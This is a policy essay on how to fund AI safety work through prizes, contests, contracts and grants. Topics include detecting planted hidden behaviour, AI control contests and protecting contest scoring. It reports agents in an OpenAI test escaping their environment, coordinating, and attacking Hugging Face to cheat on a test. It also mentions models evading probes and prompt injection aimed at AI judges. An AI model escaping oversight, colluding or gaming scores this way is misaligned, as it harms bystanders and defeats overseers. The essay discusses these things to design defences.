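Demand for auditing is growing, at least in companies' pledges. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, and the companies choose whom to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that developers run themselves or buy from firms they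 choose. Such a market may reward auditors for being easy to work with.

Prizes depend on publicity. Delaney notes that a famous prize can attract more effort than its cash value would justify, but that this dependence on publicity makes prizes a poor fit for sensitive work. Contests also give teams a reason to hide early results and failures from one another, so Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that share what they have found.

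Delaney adds a financial argument for prizes for donors whose investments are growing fast. A donor who expects to double their money can pay twice as much later for the same sacrifice. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If both expect to double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth the same to a researcher as £1 million now. A researcher who has to borrow to do the work may value the later prize less than that, so this argument should not override the four tests.

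| Problem | Can anyone measure success? | Can outsiders do the work? | Is there a buyer? | Is it safe to publish? | Suggested tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Partly, by attacking the defences | Only on components | Yes, except for the most expensive defences | Designs yes, weaknesses no | Milestone contracts and a purchase guarantee |
| Detecting hidden behaviour | Yes, if organisers plant it | Yes, on open-weight models | A few developers and auditors | Methods yes, test models no | A recurring prize contest |
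| The science of evaluation | Seldom | Partly | Growing, but not for shared methods | Mostly | Grants lasting several years |
| Securing agents | Yes, in a test environment | Yes | Yes | After a delay | A challenge programme |
| Verifying claims about training or chips | Yes, for a physical device | Mostly | Not yet | Mostly | A prototype prize, then a purchase guarantee |

### Protecting model weights

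Companies already have good reason to protect their model weights from ordinary thieves, so public money should go to defences against hostile states. Outsiders can develop better chips and access controls, but they can't attack a real data centre without its owner's consent, and publishing its weaknesses would help thieves. An open contest for the complete system is therefore a bad idea.

The essay *pulling on ai safety with money* suggests paying for any cheap measure that lowers the risk of weight theft by a set percentage, as judged by independent superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The funder would not have to pick researchers, but nobody could check the forecasts. Suppose the superforecasters judged that a tool had cut a company's yearly risk of theft from 10% to 8%. Confirming such a small difference would take more than 3,000 company-years of records with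 the tool and as many without it. Few companies hold weights that a hostile state would want, and some thefts may never be discovered. Entrants might find it easier to persuade the forecasters than to improve security.

Milestone contracts like NASA's would suit this problem better. A government could pay two or three suppliers to each build a small, secure computer cluster, have a vetted red team attack each one in private, and promise to buy computing time from any supplier whose cluster withstood the attack.

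The strongest objection to a purchase guarantee is that its standard would go out of date as attackers studied the defences and changed their methods, whereas pneumococcal vaccines could meet one published standard for years. The government could keep the standard current by requiring defences to survive a new attack each year before it paid suppliers again. But that would make suppliers' income less certain, and certain income is the reason for a purchase guarantee. A fair compromise would be to guarantee the first few years' purchases and make later ones depend on new tests.

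### Hidden behaviour and false alarms

A prize contest suits the search for hidden behaviour, because organisers can plant a flaw and so know the right answer. Outsiders can work on open-weight models without anyone's permission. Delaney cites a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged people to find a hidden trigger in an open-weight model. A recurring contest modelled on CASP, with new test models each time, would show whether the methods were improving.

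However, a detector that wins such a contest may be almost useless in practice. For example, a detector used on 100,000 models might catch 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

| | Contest, where half the models are flawed | Real use, where one in 1,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 50,000 | 100 |
| Flawed models caught | 45,000 | 90 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
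| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. Its alarms become unreliable in real use because sound models vastly outnumber flawed ones. If p is the share of models that are flawed and f is the share of sound models that the detector wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + f(1 − p))

If one model in 1,000 is flawed, the false-alarm rate f must fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. A contest that ranks entries by overall accuracy on an even mix of flawed and sound models gives teams little reason to make that reduction. It would rank this detector, which is right 92.5% of the time on such a mix, above one that caught 80% of flawed models and almost never raised a false alarm.

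Organisers should rank detectors by how many flawed models they catch while wrongly flagging no more than one sound model in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit, they would need to test it on about 3,000 sound models without a single false alarm. They can measure the two error rates separately, so they would not need 1,000 sound models for every flawed one. About 200 flawed models would be enough to estimate a 90% detection rate to within about four percentage points.

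Training 3,000 large models from scratch would cost far too much. Organisers could make cheap variants of a few existing models, but variants of the same model share its quirks, so they would provide weaker evidence than 3,000 unrelated models. A sponsor may have to run the full test only on small models and accept a less precise estimate for large ones.

The prize could also pay more for alarms that come with evidence. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required an input that made a program fail, and this prize could similarly require a detector to produce the trigger and show the model misbehaving. A person could then dismiss most false alarms quickly. A working trigger would not prove that anyone had planted the flaw, since sound models also misbehave on some inputs, but it would give the owner something specific to investigate.

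Combining detectors is another option. If three detectors had these error rates and made independent mistakes, all three would flag a flawed model 73% of the time. Even if only one model in 1,000 were flawed, about 85% of the models flagged by all three would be flawed. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so organisers could offer a separate prize for the entry that most improves results when combined with existing methods. This would give a team with a mediocre but unusual detector a reason to enter.

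The right limit depends on who will use the detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer that checks ten models a year would get about one false alarm every two years and could investigate each one, while a website that checked a million models would get about 50,000. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how common serious hidden behaviour is.

The main objection, as with earlier trojan-detection contests, is that detectors may learn the organiser's way of planting flaws and miss those that arise in training or that a skilled attacker would hide. Hidden behaviour may also change to escape detection. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from laboratories, universities and government, lists among the weaknesses of current tools that models can learn to evade probes, which are simple programs that read a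 model's internal activity. Organisers can reduce the first problem by having separate teams plant the flaws in the final round, using methods that entrants have never seen. A good score would still show only that a detector can find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

### The science of evaluation

Evaluation researchers want to know what a test result means, for example whether a model that behaves well in a short test will still do so over weeks of use. The Seoul account lists evaluations that use only a fraction of the computing power a model has in real use. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science, even as OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators more work.

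Nobody can write a scoring formula for a better theory of testing, so grants suit this work best. They should last several years, because people have to use a model for a while before researchers can check whether a test predicted its real failures. Prizes can help with narrower problems, such as predicting benchmark results, as in Stanford's contest. Delaney also considers regular prizes for the best safety papers at major conferences, but doubts that judging them would be a good use of experts' time.

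Public funders should support shared auditing methods and leave routine testing to AI companies. The best argument against public grants is that companies that have promised to hire auditors could reasonably pay for this research themselves. They probably will pay for audits of their own models, but they have less reason to pay for a method that every rival can use, or for one that could show their earlier tests were worthless.

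### Securing agents

Organisers can measure an agent's security by giving it tasks and letting other people attack it. Entrants need only ordinary access to a model, and businesses want the results. These conditions suit a challenge programme that combines grants for shared tools with repeated contests, as ARIA plans for its Arena.

Delaney proposes one contest in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Entrants would build a supervisor from a weak model and use it to watch a stronger model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. To win, the supervisor would have to catch malicious actions with a set reliability and within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because a company will not pay for a supervisor that costs more than the agent. False alarms also matter, because if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day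 and the supervisor wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review 100 harmless actions every day.

The case against public funding is stronger here than for the other four problems, because companies that sell or use agents already need to secure them. A funder can answer this objection by choosing work that no single company has reason to do, such as work on Kraprayoon's example of harm caused by many agents together, rather than protection for one company's customer-service agent.

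### Claims about training and chips

A developer may claim that the model it released is the one that testers examined, or that a data centre runs models but does not train them. Outsiders usually have to trust such claims. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, contrasts this with proprietary operating systems, whose components commonly have a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. No outsider can confirm that an AI company's published safety tests were complete or used the system that the public gets.

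*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties could produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. The methods discussed included recomputation, in which an inspector reruns a sample of the work and compares the results; sensors that monitor the hardware from outside; and zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

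Delaney considers this the most promising field for AI safety prizes, because a sponsor can describe in technical detail what it wants. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has promoted one candidate, a device that data-centre owners could add to existing machines so that the machines could run AI models but not train them. A sponsor could give a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number of finished devices.

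The prototype would have to pass two tests. An ordinary customer would have to get nearly the same speed as before, and a red team with physical possession of the machine would have to fail to train a model on it. The second test is much harder than a normal product test, because an attacker would own the building, control the power supply and have months to work in private.

A philanthropist can promise to buy 1,000 such devices but can't make data-centre owners install them, and few owners would limit their machines unless a law or treaty required it. A prototype prize could still be worthwhile, because governments are unlikely to agree on a rule they can't check. Funders should wait to offer the larger purchase guarantee until a government has committed to using the device.

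### The 2025 memo

In a June 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon recommends different tools for different stages of research: fast grants for basic science, purchase guarantees where developers can meet clear technical milestones, and DARPA and IARPA programmes for riskier national security work. This comes close to applying the measurement test, but Kraprayoon does not assess each problem for access, buyers or safe publication.

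The main proposal is a research consortium led by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, they would get early access to discoveries, share costs and have government-funded researchers work on their problems. They would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the results for its own purposes without limit.

A consortium like this would help academics who otherwise can't access advanced models. Its weakness is the offer to work on companies' own "deployment challenges". These are the problems companies are most likely to pay to solve anyway, and Sematech spent most of its research money on projects due to produce results within three years. DARPA and NSF could reserve a fixed share of the consortium's budget for problems the member companies did not choose.

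Kraprayoon's memo supports fast grants by citing an earlier NSF scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. But it gives no comparable rate for ordinary grants, so the figure doesn't show that speed helped. The stronger argument is that AI models change so quickly that research on one may be out of date before a normal grant arrives.

Kraprayoon proposes a purchase guarantee for secure clusters big enough to train large models, but sets no price, quantity or security standard. The vaccine donors had to settle the equivalent terms before manufacturers could judge whether their offer was worth taking. Secure clusters are a sensible target for a guarantee, but without these terms the proposal does not yet give a company any reason to invest.

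Kraprayoon also proposes a fellowship that would fund young researchers and recruit some of them to run the fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year, nearly twice the $21 million in federal AI prizes that Crawford and Wulkan counted over the decade to 2020. Agencies could start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. The memo suggests that they fund the wider plan with 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds. This would not require a new law, but it would take money from other AI research.

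### The AI Grand Challenges Act

Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the Senate referred it to a committee. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte support the plan in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the National Science Foundation (NSF) a year to start a programme of AI prizes. For each contest, NSF would have to publish a specific problem, targets, measures of success and a procedure for checking entries.

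That duty would be valuable because vague criteria have caused trouble since the longitude reward, but it would also favour problems that are easy to measure. NSF could run contests on planted flaws or verification devices under these rules, but not on most of the science of evaluation.

Safety has a small place in the bill. The bill lists 16 categories of challenge, including agriculture and space, and safety is one of eight topics in the 16th, alongside privacy, bias and others. NSF would have to hold contests in at least one category, so it could comply without holding one on safety. The only specific contest the bill requires is on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner.

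The bill provides no money. NSF could accept funds from other agencies, companies and charities, as long as it ignored that support when picking winners. Agencies already have the legal power to run prizes and accept donations, so without an appropriation the bill would mostly add duties. It would also give donors much of the say over which challenges went ahead. An AI company might be more willing to sponsor a contest on crop yields than one on hidden behaviour in its own models.

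*Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Senator Cory Booker's office, describes prizes of at least $1 million for each competition, but the bill's text requires at least $1 million for each *winner*. A contest with eight winners, like SafeBench, would therefore cost at least $8 million instead of $250,000. NSF also could not pay small rewards for individual breaks, as red-teaming contests do, or give modest prizes for partial results. Congress could allow these smaller awards by applying the minimum to each competition's total purse.

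Winners would have to be organisations incorporated and mainly based in the United States, or individuals, alone or in a group, who are citizens or permanent residents. Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest with partners from two Korean universities, might have needed to enter through an American organisation. This restriction seems a drawback for safety research, because Americans benefit from a good test wherever its inventor lives.

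### Paying laboratories to inspect one another

Another plan starts from the access problem. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a non-profit called SFC was offering $5 million to $20 million in prizes to encourage AI laboratories to help inspect one another. The investor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to $5 million more, for a maximum total of $20 million.

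The inspections are "independently supervised and peer-assisted", or ISPA. A non-governmental organisation with auditing expertise starts and leads each inspection on the public's behalf. It hires one laboratory as a contractor to supply staff, computing power and AI models, and a second laboratory agrees to be inspected. The inspections cover dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft from the laboratory or an AI system escaping from its test environment.

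ISPA addresses a shortage of independent inspectors, since few people outside the leading laboratories know how to inspect one and an independent organisation would struggle to pay for the computing. A laboratory also has an interest in its rivals' security, because an escaped model could attack anyone. Inspections could cover work that outside testers miss when they see a model only shortly before release.

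A laboratory inspecting a rival, however, might try to learn the rival's secrets or exaggerate flaws to delay its next model. Two laboratories that inspect each other might also quietly agree to be lenient. The supervisor could limit what inspectors take away and keep control of the final report. It could also, with the inspected laboratory's consent, plant a few known weaknesses and withhold payment from an inspector that failed to report them. The same method works for testing detectors of hidden behaviour.

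The sponsors also need to decide what to pay for. Paying for completed inspections gives participants a reason to complete easy ones. If the sponsors pay only when serious flaws are found, an honest inspection of a secure laboratory will earn nothing. They could instead pay the supervisor for the quality of its work, judged against a published plan, and add a bonus when the inspected laboratory fixes what the inspectors found. This arrangement is closer to a milestone contract than to a prize, and it suits the task better.

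In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals, responded to companies' promises in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. ISPA could supply access and resources, but a prize of this size is unlikely to make a laboratory delay a valuable model, so the influence of the evaluators' findings will depend on publication, customers or the law.

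### When entrants use AI

Capable AI has reduced the work of entering a contest more than the work of judging entries. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reports that Google had warned of invented bugs and trivial findings in March, the same year it praised AI for speeding up the search for real bugs.

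Refundable deposits could deter people from submitting AI-written reports in bulk without costing careful researchers much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bounty pays $5,000, an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, and one in 1,000 is valid. Each report then earns its sender an average profit of $4, so sending thousands makes sense. If a review costs $50, the sponsor spends $50,000 on reviewing for every valid report. A $10 deposit, which the sponsor returns only for valid reports, would turn the sender's average profit into a loss of about $6. A researcher who is right half the time would lose an average of $5 in deposits per report, against expected winnings of $2,500. A sponsor could waive the deposit for people with a good record.

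Contests with human judges can't filter entries so easily. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging a three-day AI safety contest in September that drew 971 registrations and 234 entries. The organisers allowed 20 to 30 minutes per report, so reading every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours. Schipper judged only eight, and a script he wrote to check his scores showed that his standard had still slipped by three-quarters of a level. A contest with ten times as many AI-written entries would need many more judges or a first round that a program can score.

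Cheaper research should also mean a smaller purse. In the $10 million example at the start, an attempt cost $1 million, had a 20% chance of success and attracted eight teams. If AI cut the cost to $10,000 and the chance stayed the same, about 1,000 teams would enter. Twenty teams would give the sponsor a 99% chance of a solution, so the rest would mostly add to the judging. A purse of about $200,000 would be enough to attract twenty. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if all the teams use the same model and it fails in the same places each time.

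Older prize rules may not specify who can win. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes, and nobody claimed it for nearly 20 years. Then an AI agent acting for a man called Arkadiy e-mailed him six findings. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* recounts how Lisi asked the public whether to pay or to disqualify the agent, either because it wasn't a person or because the errors had entered the notes years after the contest, and then paid. Organisers of larger contests should name a person or organisation responsible for each entry and set a closing date, so that they don't have to settle such questions after someone has won.

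A laboratory may also enter with a model that nobody else can use. This hardly matters if the sponsor only wants a solution and the solution works without that model. But a laboratory that can solve the problem quickly might have done so without a prize, and its victory would discourage the newcomers that many sponsors hope to attract. Delaney suggests limiting some safety prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, partly because cash motivates them more.

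Two divisions would often be better than a ban. Anyone could enter the open division with any tools, while entrants in the other would all use the same public model and have the same computing budget. Comparing the results would also show how much of the winner's lead came from its model, which observers could only estimate after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

### Protecting the scoring system

AI agents in a contest can attack the scoring system as well as work on the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment, with their usual safeguards removed. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter (*AISN #78*), they were trying to cheat on a test by finding existing solutions. In *AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report that the agents had communicated and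 worked together before the attack.

That was an internal test with no prize. In a contest with $1 million at stake, entrants would have a reason to build agents that pursue the score by any means, and some might not look closely at how an agent had earned it. The victim might also be a bystander, as Hugging Face was. A held-out test protects a contest only while its answers stay secret from the agents as well as the entrants.

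Answers are safest when they don't exist yet, as with the structures of many CASP proteins. Organisers of a contest to detect hidden behaviour could likewise collect the detectors first and plant the flaws afterwards. Where answers must exist in advance, organisers should keep them and the grading program on separate machines that entrants' systems can't reach, and score a saved copy of each entry after the run finishes. They could also leave false answers where only a cheating agent would find them, and disqualify any entry that used one.

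Delaney hopes that future models will take over much of the work of assessing entries, which would ease the burden Schipper describes. AI judges would also add another weakness, because an entrant could hide instructions to the judge in a report or in a program's comments, the same kind of prompt injection that attackers use against agents. Sponsors can have people recheck the winning entries and a random sample of the losing ones, since an attack on the judge might lower rivals' scores as well as raise the attacker's.

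Before a contest opens, its sponsor should pay a separate red team to attack the scoring system and should delay the launch if the team succeeds. This is especially important for ARIA's Arena, where entrants will bring agents built to attack other agents and the scores will determine who gets £1 million.
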